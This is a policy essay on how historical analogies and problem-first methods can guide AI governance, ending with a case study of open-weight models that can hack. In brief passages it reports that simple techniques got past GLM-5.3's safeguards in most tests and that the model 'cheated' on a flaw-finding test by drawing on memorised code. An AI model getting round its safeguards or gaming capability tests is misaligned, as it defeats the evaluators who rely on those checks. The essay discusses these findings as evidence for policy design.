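Many people who reject the nuclear comparison replace it with another. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI is a normal technology in the way that electricity and the internet are. They expect its effects to arrive over decades, because people and organisations change slowly. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors for about forty years, until owners rearranged whole buildings around them.

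This argument is better than many because it is based on a cause. Like factories that adopted electric motors, companies that adopt AI have to reorganise their work, so the effects on the economy may well be slow. But electric motors couldn't help anyone redesign a factory, while AI can help to plan its own adoption. The argument also doesn't cover every danger. Someone who uses a model to make a biological weapon needs a laboratory and some skill, but doesn't have to wait for the rest of the economy to adapt.

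Other critics prefer the internet as a model. Engineers developed it by sharing their designs openly, and in 1995 the US government handed its main research network over to private companies. Vermeer connects this history with a 2023 statement published by Mozilla, which argues that openness and broad access are the best way to make AI safe. But the early internet posed no obvious threat to human life, and its designers mostly shared the same values. Vermeer thinks people who want to govern AI this way need to explain how they would deal with catastrophic risks and hostile competitors.

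People who warn about AI can be just as selective. Some compare it to a chimpanzee that a family raises from infancy, which is charming when young and attacks someone as an adult. But people also raise golden retrievers, which rarely attack their owners. Unless the speaker can explain why training an AI model is more like raising a chimpanzee than a golden retriever, the comparison shows only what the speaker already believes.

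### Whether policy can avoid comparison

One response is to drop analogies and argue directly from how AI works. This suits engineering questions, but predictions about how companies and governments will behave have to draw on experience. A government can add to that experience by running a trial, for example by inspecting three data centres before it designs a system for three thousand, so the historian Robert Crowcroft overstates the case when he calls the past our only source of information about what works (*A Framework for Foresight*, in Donato 2024). But even a trial is useful only if later inspections turn out like the first ones. Extrapolating a trend similarly assumes that whatever drove the trend will continue.

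Policymakers can't avoid all comparison, but they don't have to rely on one hand-picked case. An analogy that only explains an idea needs no further support. If it is meant as evidence of what usually happens, someone has to collect all the relevant cases, including those that count against the argument. Röhrlich describes how new technologies since the telegraph, whose international union dates from 1865, have led to calls for new international laws and organisations. Her examples range from civil aviation to stem cells. A researcher could count how many of those calls led to an institution, and how many of those institutions worked. These counts would be rough, but better evidence than the IAEA alone.

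### Neustadt and May's procedure

The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May wanted officials to be more careful with the historical comparisons they were going to make anyway. In *Thinking in Time* (1986) they set out short exercises, which Donato summarises. Officials first sort their beliefs about the new situation into what they know, what is unclear and what they only presume. When somebody mentions a past case, they list how it resembles the present one and how it differs. May advised them to discuss the case further if they couldn't find at least three of each. Officials also put odds on the outcomes they expect and ask what new facts would change their minds. NASA's guidance on using history includes several of the same steps.

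The exercises slow people down when they are about to base a plan on a precedent. People who call for "an IAEA for AI" have chosen a solution before anyone has described the problem. Officials who sort the facts first notice, for instance, that they only presume dangerous models will keep needing large numbers of chips.

Neustadt and May's best example is the Cuban Missile Crisis. Officials compared an American air strike on Cuba with Japan's surprise attack on Pearl Harbor, and the comparison helped persuade Kennedy not to strike at once. The officials dropped less useful parallels with Suez and the Berlin blockade. But good luck also helped prevent a war, so the peaceful outcome is weak evidence that careful use of history works.

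### Swine flu in 1976

The question about new facts comes from one of the cases that went less well. In early 1976 a flu normally found in pigs spread among army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. Thirteen fell ill and one died, and blood tests suggested that up to 500 had caught the virus. It was related to the virus blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. By March, doctors had found no outbreak anywhere else.

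*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) describes how fear of a swine flu pandemic grew as the news moved up through the government. On 10 March an advisory committee met at the Center for Disease Control (CDC). Most members privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they didn't compare their estimates. The CDC's director, David Sencer, then wrote a memo that called widespread swine flu "a strong possibility". On 15 March the health secretary, David Mathews, told the budget director that the virus would kill a million Americans that year.

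Mathews treated the chance of a pandemic as though it were the chance of one as deadly as 1918's. If the chance of a pandemic was 2%, and the chance that it would be that deadly was also 2%, the chance of another 1918 was one in 2,500.

On 24 March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. Neustadt and May's first exercise would have sorted the evidence roughly as follows.

| Known | Unclear | Presumed |
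|---|---|---|
| The virus had spread between people in one camp | Whether it would return in the autumn | A new strain always brings a pandemic |
| Most people under 50 had no antibodies to it | How severe it would be | The vaccine had no serious side effects |
| Manufacturers had to secure eggs soon to make the vaccine | How many doses children would need | Vaccination couldn't wait for a second outbreak |

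The comparison with 1918 passes May's test, with at least three similarities and three differences. The two viruses were of related types, both infected young soldiers, and young adults had little protection against either. But by 1976 doctors had antibiotics for the pneumonia that killed many victims in 1918, and scientists could make a vaccine. The virus had also been mild when it last circulated among people, in the 1920s, and it had failed to spread beyond the camp. These differences were good reasons to expect fewer deaths, though they didn't rule out a pandemic.

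#### The question nobody answered

At the March meeting Russell Alexander, a public health professor, asked what evidence would make the government stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead, but nobody answered. In their closing chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that officials should have made two separate decisions. Manufacturers needed to secure eggs within about two weeks, but the decision to inject people could have waited for a clear trigger, such as a second outbreak of a certain size.

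Sencer's staff replied that the vaccine took two weeks to work, and air travellers could spread flu across the country in less time. Another official worried about how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator.

Vaccination began on 1 October. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) reports that 45 million people received the vaccine in ten weeks and that the budget was $137 million. The pandemic never came. *The Swine Flu Affair* records a single case that autumn, in Missouri, that investigators couldn't trace directly to pigs.

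In late November doctors began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis and sometimes death, in vaccinated people. The government stopped the programme on 16 December. Epidemiologists later estimated that there was about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 450 among 45 million.

#### Judging the decision without the ending

Officials couldn't know in March that the virus would disappear, so it is fairer to judge their decision by its expected results than by what happened. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pandemic would kill 40,000 people, that vaccinating everyone at once would save half of them, and that side effects would kill 100. If the government waited for a second outbreak, it would vaccinate only if the pandemic came, but vaccination would then save fewer people. The table shows the expected number of lives saved,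 minus deaths from side effects.

| Chance of a pandemic | Vaccinate at once | Wait, and lose a fifth of the benefit | Wait, and lose half of the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3,900 | 3,180 | 1,980 |
| 2% | 300 | 318 | 198 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 80 | 50 |

At 20%, vaccinating at once is clearly best. At 2%, the choice depends on how much harm the delay would do, and at 0.5% waiting is better either way. The committee members never discussed their private estimates, even though these covered a range wide enough to change the right policy. Officials also didn't expect the side effects, but Alexander had a general reason for caution that didn't depend on foreseeing them. He thought doctors shouldn't put foreign material into 200 million bodies unless they need to.

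Ordering the vaccine was easy to defend in March. Keeping to the original plan was harder to defend as months passed without another outbreak, since the chance of a pandemic had presumably fallen. Sencer and Millar maintain that overreacting is better than underreacting when lives are at stake, and that if swine flu had spread, the benefit of the vaccine would have far outweighed its small risk. This is a good argument for having the vaccine ready, but a much weaker one for using it before the virus reappeared. They concede that a programme is harder to change or stop once a president has announced it as his own.

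They also say that the CDC deliberately played down 1918, and they blame a member of Mathews's staff for raising it with the White House. But Sencer's memo, which is better evidence than his recollection thirty years later, listed the link with 1918 among its first facts, along with a figure of 450,000 American deaths.

Advocates of chip inspections for AI could answer Alexander's question before the inspections begin. They might say, for example, that they would change the system if someone trained a dangerous model with fewer than 1,000 chips. A government that had announced this in advance would find it easier to admit that its original plan no longer worked.

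### Four precedents at once

Neustadt and May's exercises mostly examine one comparison at a time. Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering at once.

Encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them, is the least familiar of the four as a model for AI. In the 1970s the US National Security Agency feared that foreigners would use it to hide their communications. The agency tried to stop public funding for the research, and then to limit its spread with arms export rules. It had more success after it began talking to academics in 1979 and they agreed on a limited security review. This agreement broke down as banks and online shops came to need strong encryption, and the government largely gave up its export controls around 2000. Determined users abroad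 had obtained strong encryption despite the controls. The weak versions that companies had made for export left security flaws that experts were still finding in 2015.

The history of genetic engineering includes a success and a failure. In the 1970s, scientists voluntarily paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. About 140 people, including a Soviet delegation, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on safety rules under which the work could continue. In 2018, a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies from embryos he had edited. He had broken Chinese regulations and was later sentenced to three years in prison, but other researchers had known about the work and not stopped it.

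Vermeer matches the precedents to different kinds of AI. If dangerous AI needs large resources and equipment that inspectors can track, nuclear governance may be useful. If AI poses little risk, the internet is a better guide. If AI is dangerous but cheap to develop, Vermeer suggests learning from genetic engineering and avoiding the mistakes made with encryption.

This is more helpful than asking which technology AI resembles most, because each precedent comes with a condition that people can check. But the same AI model can meet different conditions at different times. While a company is training it on thousands of chips, it resembles nuclear technology. Once its weights are public, it is closer to encryption. That match is still imperfect, because a skilled programmer can write encryption software from a published description, but nobody can reconstruct a model's weights from one.

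Comparing several cases also helps to test explanations. The table simplifies Vermeer's account and splits genetic engineering into its two episodes.

| Case | Physical things to control? | Agreement on the rules? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Among most states | Mostly successful |
| Internet | Yes | Among its engineers | Mostly successful |
| Encryption | No | At first | Failed |
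| Combining DNA, 1975 | Yes | Yes | Successful |
| Editing embryos, 2018 | Yes | Partial | Failed |

Agreement on the rules fits all five cases better than whether governments had something physical to control. Physical control could explain the other rows but not the last, because embryos are physical and control of embryo editing failed too. Vermeer emphasises agreement, and therefore doubts that a pause in AI research would succeed without agreement about the risks. Vermeer also points out that many people who signed a call for a pause in 2023 promptly ignored it.

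### Few cases and biased choices

Five cases are too few to settle the matter. The encryption rules also set the government against the commercial interests of a growing industry, which could explain their failure just as well as the lack of agreement does. If so, governments might control model weights by making security profitable for AI companies, but that would not be enough if the encryption rules failed because software is too easy to copy.

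The results also depend on what counts as success. Vermeer defines a failure as a harmful outcome that follows from a breach of existing controls. Embryo editing counts as a failure by this definition because of one scientist's experiment, but nuclear governance still counts as mostly successful despite North Korea's bomb. Agreement is also hard to measure independently of compliance, because people tend to say a group agreed on the rules when its members followed them.

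Careful comparison can't correct for cases that nobody included. Vermeer chose the four technologies mainly because influential people were already citing them in debates about AI, so the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, which governments phased out under a 1987 treaty, were unlikely to be chosen. Neustadt and May's exercises have a similar limit, because officials apply them only to precedents somebody has mentioned.

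The swine flu committee made the same mistake with a different kind of evidence. One of its members argued that every new strain found in the past had led to a pandemic. He was relying on only a few pandemics, of which those of 1918, 1957 and 1968 were the best recorded. Scientists had noticed those strains because they caused pandemics. If other strains had infected a few hundred people and died out, probably nobody would have tested for them, so the record would have looked the same.

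The choice of precedent can also go out of date. Hatz finds that early studies focused on the 1940s, while recent ones look more at the IAEA and later treaties. Hatz suggests that the most relevant comparison may change faster than researchers can publish.

No one has shown that these methods lead to better decisions about AI, either. In *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance*, Lempert, Welburn and colleagues describe a workshop that combined history with backcasting, in which people imagine a future and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. They found the combination promising, but recommend that future workshops formally test whether the history adds anything.

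## Designing rules from the problem instead of from a precedent

Neustadt and May's exercises help only after somebody has mentioned a past case. A government can also start with the harm it wants to prevent and work out what would prevent it before anyone suggests a past institution as a model. There are four main ways to do this, and it can combine them.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Main weakness |
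|---|---|---|---|
| Design by function | A named harm and its causes | A list of tasks, and who does each | Nobody may have the power to do a task |
| Reference-class forecasting | The outcomes of a defined group of past cases | A probability or a range | Several groups may be reasonable |
| Scenarios and games | A draft rule and several possible futures | The futures in which the rule fails | People may leave out the future that happens |
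| Conditional rules | A measurable sign of danger | A rule that changes when the sign appears | The sign may mislead or come too late |

### Design by function

Officials who design by function begin by naming a harm precisely. "Criminals use AI to shut down hospitals" is more useful than "AI is dangerous" because officials can trace the causes of a hospital shutdown. They then list the events that would lead to the harm, and ask who could interrupt each one and what those people could observe. The answers give them a list of tasks. They wait until they have this list to decide whether an existing body can do each task or they need a new one.

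*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, starts from the functions that international bodies could perform. These include building agreement about risks, setting safety standards, monitoring compliance, controlling inputs such as chips, and giving more countries access to AI. The paper groups functions that support each other into four possible bodies: an expert commission, an organisation for standards and perhaps monitoring, a collaborative that spreads access, and a joint project for safety research. Separating the functions makes it easier to notice conflicts between them. For example, widening access can conflict with limiting dangerous uses, which is easy to miss in the phrase "CERN for AI".

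Ansari sorts twenty ways of governing deployed AI models into monitoring, verification and enforcement. Fifteen rely on technology that large providers already use. Ansari also asks who might try to evade each one, but finds that none would be adequate against a well-resourced state that runs the models itself. A list of tasks can look much more reassuring than it should if it leaves out who might try to evade the rules.

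The tasks usually end up divided among several bodies. Political scientists call a group of overlapping institutions, with none in charge of the others, a regime complex. Raustiala and Victor introduced the term in a 2004 study of plant genetic resources, which come under separate agreements on farming, trade, patents and the environment. Keohane and Victor argued in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011) that such a group can adapt better than a single treaty, because countries can go ahead with the parts they agree on. But the rules may conflict, and a government or company can turn to whichever body has the least demanding rules. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) suggests that a central body could be more efficient and easier for poorer countries to take part in, but warns that a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation,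 because it would be hard to change.

AI already has the beginnings of a regime complex, with UN experts, national testing institutes, European law and American export controls. A list of tasks can show its gaps. For instance, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of frontier models doesn't cover open-weight models.

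Nobody seems to have compared agencies that governments designed by function with agencies they copied from a precedent. The case for designing by function therefore rests mostly on the logical argument that a task nobody has listed is unlikely to get done.

### Forecasting from a reference class

In the 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky noticed that people who plan a project think about its details and ignore how long similar projects took. They recommended starting with the similar projects, which are called the reference class. The forecaster defines the class before looking at the outcomes, collects every case that belongs to it, and calculates how often each outcome occurred, which is the base rate. The forecaster then adjusts the base rate for what is unusual about the new case and explains the size of the adjustment.

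Suppose a closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private, gains a new ability to break into computers. How long until anyone can download a model with the same ability?

One possible class is major open-weight releases. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka counted the days between each release and that of the earliest public closed model with at least the same general score. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese news summary, lists his results for five models as 64, 71, 95, 130 and 175 days, which gives a median of 95 days.

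Another class is tests of hacking ability. Barry's October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model on these tests was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier.

If defenders need 150 days to repair their software, the choice of class determines whether they are likely to finish in time. Four of Raschka's five models arrived within 150 days, so the defenders would have about a one in five chance. With Epoch AI's lag of six and a half months, or about 200 days, they would finish with seven weeks to spare. Both classes are defensible, since Raschka's has more releases and Epoch AI's measures the ability that matters here.

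Other researchers add to the range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months on general ability since January 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3's predecessor. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 public and private benchmarks. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports an estimate from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

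| What the researchers compared | Source | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, five releases | Raschka | 2–6 months |
| General ability since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Public benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 8–10 months |
| Hacking, GLM-5.2 | AISI | 4–7 months |
| Hacking, GLM-5.3 | Barry | 6–7 months |
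| Hacking, GLM-5.3 | NIST | About 4 months |

The last two rows describe the same model, so the choice of tests matters as much as the choice of class. The longer lag on private benchmarks may mean that some developers train their models on material similar to the public ones. If so, public scores underestimate how much time defenders have.

A forecaster can also adjust too much for a recent trend. Doubleword's *Prediction*, a company blog post, forecast that a frontier open model would come out on 3 December 2026. In its data, open models' lag in coding had shrunk from 15 months to one or two, but their average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months. On 3 December the best open-weight model was still 93 days behind.

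#### Evidence that it helps

The best evidence comes from construction and from forecasting contests. *Curbing Optimism Bias and Strategic Misrepresentation in Planning* (Flyvbjerg 2008) describes an early use of base rates to estimate the cost of Edinburgh's tram. The planners expected to spend £320 million, including a reserve. Past rail projects suggested they needed £400 million for an 80% chance of staying within budget. The tram cost £776 million, so the base rate moved the estimate in the right direction but not nearly far enough.

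Green and Armstrong (2007) tested a related procedure in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*. They asked experts to predict decisions in eight real conflicts. Experts who used their own judgement were right 32% of the time. Experts using the procedure listed similar past conflicts, rated how similar each was and noted how it ended. An administrator then derived forecasts from their lists, and 46% of these were right. This suggests that analogies are more useful when a fixed procedure turns them into a prediction, though more than half the predictions were still wrong.

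Officials have room to improve at judging probabilities. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgements by nearly 2,000 national security officials from over 40 countries. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. Some officials spent two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence, and their average error score fell from 0.291 to 0.274. That was still worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering "50%" to every question. The warning didn't teach them to use reference classes, but Friedman also cites an experiment in which an hour of online training, which included base rates along with other advice, made forecasters significantly more accurate.

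### Scenarios and policy games

A government can also test a rule without deciding which future is most likely. Planners describe several plausible futures, work out how the rule would perform in each, and look for those where it fails badly. They then change the rule and test it again. Ansari, for example, considers each mechanism under national regulation, international agreements, industry self-regulation and control by cloud marketplaces, which helps show which mechanisms would still work without a treaty.

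The table applies the method to open-weight models that are good at hacking. The numbers are invented costs to society, so lower is better.

| Rule | Open models mostly help attackers | Open models mostly help defenders | AI changes society slowly | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International ban on releasing the weights | 40 | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| No rule | 100 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Delay release until urgent repairs are complete | 55 | 10 | 8 | 15 |

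A rule's regret in a given future is how much worse it does than the best rule for that future. A delay is never the best rule, but its regret is always small. Narayanan and Kapoor argue similarly in *AI as Normal Technology* that drastic rules against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

Probabilities still matter. If we leave out the slow future, the ban has the lower expected loss once the chance that open models mostly help attackers exceeds 73%. A government that is nearly sure which future it faces shouldn't choose a rule just because it does tolerably well in every possible future.

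In a policy game, people play the parts of governments, companies and attackers, and an umpire introduces surprises. Such games are useful when the result depends on how others respond. Green (2002) compared ways of predicting decisions in six real conflicts. People who used unaided judgement were right 28% of the time, game theorists 37%, and groups who acted out the conflict 64%. The conflicts were mostly disputes between a few parties with clear interests, so the advantage may not hold for a technology that nobody has used yet.

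A good game doesn't guarantee a good decision either. In 2019 the American government ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise that simulated a flu pandemic starting in China. It revealed shortages of medical supplies and confusion over which agency was in charge. Officials had fixed few of these problems by the time COVID-19 arrived a few months later.

Scenarios can even make forecasts worse. Tetlock found in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that experts who worked through many detailed scenarios tended to give them probabilities that added up to more than 100%, because each story seemed plausible by itself. Friedman found a similar bias without scenarios. When some officials judged a statement and others judged its opposite, the two groups' average probabilities added up to 110%. Planners are therefore safer using scenarios to find weaknesses in a rule than to estimate how likely a future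 is.

### Conditional rules

A conditional rule specifies in advance what evidence would tighten it, relax it or end it. It needs a measurable indicator, a threshold, a body to do the measuring, an action to take when the threshold is reached, and a default for when people cannot agree.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had an unusual default. If a participant reported a serious violation, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Russia and China couldn't block them with a veto. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China refused to recognise them, which shows that a default can get round a veto without making countries enforce the result.

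American air pollution law also adjusts its limits to new evidence, but more slowly. The Environmental Protection Agency must review its limits every five years, though it has often been late. It set an annual limit of 15 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre in 1997, and lowered it to 12 in 2012 and 9 in 2024 as studies found harm at lower levels. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for other American safety and environmental programmes that both planned to revisit their rules and collected new evidence for the purpose, and found only five. We therefore have examples of conditional rules that worked, but too few to know how often such rules work.

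The June 2026 directive against Anthropic's models shows the problem with having no published condition for revoking access. *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026) describes alarm abroad that the United States would revoke access to AI case by case.

A condition written into law may still go unenforced. The newsletter *AI #179 Part 2* notes that the Frontier Act would create an emergency shutdown power and let the regulator change the Act's thresholds. But the Act would also put one Commerce Department official in charge of enforcement and prevent states from acting instead. If that official wasn't interested, nobody would enforce the conditions.

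### A capability that nobody can recall

Autonomous hacking is a useful test for these methods because the ability has already spread from a closed model to an open one. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected defenders. Z.ai released GLM-5.3, the open model, in August after delaying it by two weeks for safety tests. The Straits Times reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos.

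In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) add that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open-weight models.

#### Who could interrupt the harm

The harm to prevent is an attack that disables hospitals or other essential services. Design by function divides the route to it into events.

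| Event | Who could interrupt it | What they could observe |
|---|---|---|
| A closed model learns to attack software | Its developer and government testers | Test results |
| Another developer matches it and plans to publish the weights | That developer and its government | Tests before release |
| People download the model and remove its safeguards | Almost nobody | Very little |
| An attacker obtains enough computers to run it | Cloud companies | Who rents large numbers of chips |
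| The attacker finds a flaw that nobody has repaired | Software makers and their customers | Which versions people still use |
| The victim can't restore its systems | The victim, its insurer and the government | Results of recovery drills |

Since almost nobody can act once people have the weights, the useful tasks come before the release or well after it. Checks by cloud companies look promising, but they may only help for a limited time. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that the open-weight model Kimi K3 takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and that one recommended setup uses at least 64 specialised chips, which most criminals would have to rent. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer matched the frontier within a year. The checks would also do nothing about a government with its own data centres.

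#### What defenders could do in the time available

Raschka's figure put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind closed models on 3 December 2026, but this gap grows every day until the next open release. Kimi's weights came out 64 days after the closed model it matched, and that is the relevant figure for someone who needs to finish repairs before an open release.

Anthropic's selected defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. To repair 10,000 flaws within the lag, software makers would have to fix about 156 a day if it lasts 64 days, 108 a day if it lasts 93, and 50 a day if it lasts Epoch AI's estimate of 200. At 60 a day, they would finish in 167 days, within the longest lag, but would still have more than 6,000 left at the end of the shortest. Because they can't know which estimate is right, they would need to begin with the flaws that could do the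 most harm.

Publishing a repair can also help attackers. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. The model worked out how to attack all six versions they tested, within 48 hours and for about $1,000 of computing each. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after they spent about $100,000. The researchers advise software makers to keep fixes private until they can deliver them, and to deliver them faster. Both browsers now update weekly, which may still be too slow.

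#### What would trigger stronger rules

A government could turn this analysis into conditional rules like these.

| Evidence | What follows | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| A closed model passes a private hacking test | Only vetted defenders get access, and urgent repairs begin | When the repairs are complete, or after six months |
| An open-weight model scores half as high | Software makers speed up updates, and hospitals practise recovery | When the repairs are complete |
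| A developer plans to publish weights that pass the test | The release waits for the repairs | After 90 days at most |
| Investigators confirm serious attacks with an open-weight model | Cloud companies check large customers, and later models can face a 180-day delay | After two years, unless legislators renew it |

The test has to measure real ability. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes a study by the security firm Irregular, which asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that researchers had planted in public code. In about 80% of the successful runs examined, code that the model had memorized in training contributed to the result. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this, so testers need code that no model was trained on.

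Tests also need enough attempts. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests and Mythos in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Suppose a model passes if it succeeds in at least 10% of attempts, and GLM-5.3's true success rate is 12.2%. It would fail about 8% of the time with 410 attempts, but about 25% of the time with 50. The rule should therefore specify the number of attempts as well as the threshold.

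Confirmed attacks are a poor trigger to rely on alone. Blanco reports that by 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Later that month, researchers disclosed so many critical flaws that some people called the month "Black October", and in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his earlier view of the risk. But disclosed flaws aren't attacks, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used. By the time they can, the model will be on thousands of computers, so the strongest rule can only cover the next model.

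A larger problem with the delay before release is that the best open-weight models are Chinese, and an American law couldn't make a developer like Z.ai wait. The United States could still require vetted access to its own closed models, faster updates, recovery drills and checks by its cloud companies without the consent of China or any foreign developer.

A delay also hurts defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Joshua Saxe, who used to lead AI security work at Meta, argues in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* that AI has so far helped defenders more than attackers. This is a reason to end the delay automatically instead of making developers prove that a release is harmless.

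### The case for resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. They expect capable models to remain widely available, so they think a plan that relies on making models safe or keeping them from the wrong people will eventually fail. They want many defences, of which aligning AI with human intentions is only one. They also argue that institutions need serious reform and can't simply protect the status quo.

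According to the newsletter *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) divide this kind of adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. Avoidance makes harmful uses less common, defence makes them less likely to succeed, and remedy reduces the damage. For example, an electricity company can practise restarting its network after a complete shutdown, and election officials can prepare to repeat a vote.

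These efforts multiply, because

expected damage = attempts × chance of success × damage per success.

If a government cuts each of the three factors by 30%, about 34% of the damage remains (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). If it cuts only one of them by 60%, 40% remains. Several moderate defences can therefore prevent more damage than one strong one. But if open-weight models increase the number of attempts tenfold, the damage will be more than three times as high as before, even with all three cuts.

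Resilience has the advantage of not depending on the forecast. A hospital that can restore its records is safer whether the lag is two months or ten, and whether the attacker uses an American model, a Chinese model or none.

The strongest reason to doubt resilience is that attackers can adapt faster than defenders. A critic quoted by The Next Web points out that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, while a hospital can't. Some harms, such as an engineered pandemic, may also be too severe to recover from. Resilience also moves much of the cost from AI developers to hospitals, schools and local governments, which did nothing to create the risk. A government could charge developers for some of that cost, though it would have trouble collecting from foreign companies that give their models away.

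Kapoor and colleagues wrote their essay to launch a research organisation, and it describes planned work more than results. They make a good case that a society with widely available AI needs resilience, but they haven't shown which measures work best or how much governments should spend on them.

### Objections to starting from the problem

Critics can reply, with some justification, that people who use these methods still rely on precedents without admitting it. The four bodies that Lewis Ho and colleagues propose have counterparts in existing organisations. Ansari draws lessons from the monitoring of financial transactions, medicines and aviation. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* advises people to trace the actual pathways to catastrophe, and attributes this lesson to debates about nuclear power and climate change. Every reference class consists of past cases, and most of the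 evidence for conditional rules comes from Iran and air pollution.

Officials who start from the problem use a precedent only as an example of how to write a rule. Once they know they need a default that survives a veto, the agreement with Iran shows them one way to write it, and they don't have to treat AI like uranium. If the example turns out to be bad, they can replace it and keep the rest of the design.

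Precedents can still influence the list of functions. Someone who writes "inspect data centres" may already be thinking of the IAEA, whereas "find out who has trained a dangerous model" leaves room for other methods, such as records from chip makers or rewards for whistleblowers. Officials can check each function by asking whether they could describe it to someone who had never heard of the institution they have in mind.

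Another objection is that the methods take too long, which is serious when defenders may have only 64 days. The Commerce Department could act quickly against Anthropic's models in June because export controls already existed, though the government lifted them within three weeks. Most of the work on conditional rules can also happen before an emergency. A small group could draft a rough chain of events in a day, but agreeing on tests and legal powers would take much longer.

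The methods may also persuade fewer people. "An IAEA for AI" is easier to remember than a forecast of "two to ten months, depending on the tests." Blair and colleagues' experiments on foreign policy are mildly encouraging, since a president who cited experts persuaded people about as well as one who cited Munich.

Politicians could design a rule around the problem it needs to solve and then use a precedent to explain it. But legislators who like the comparison may add powers or exemptions that the original institution had and the new rule doesn't need.
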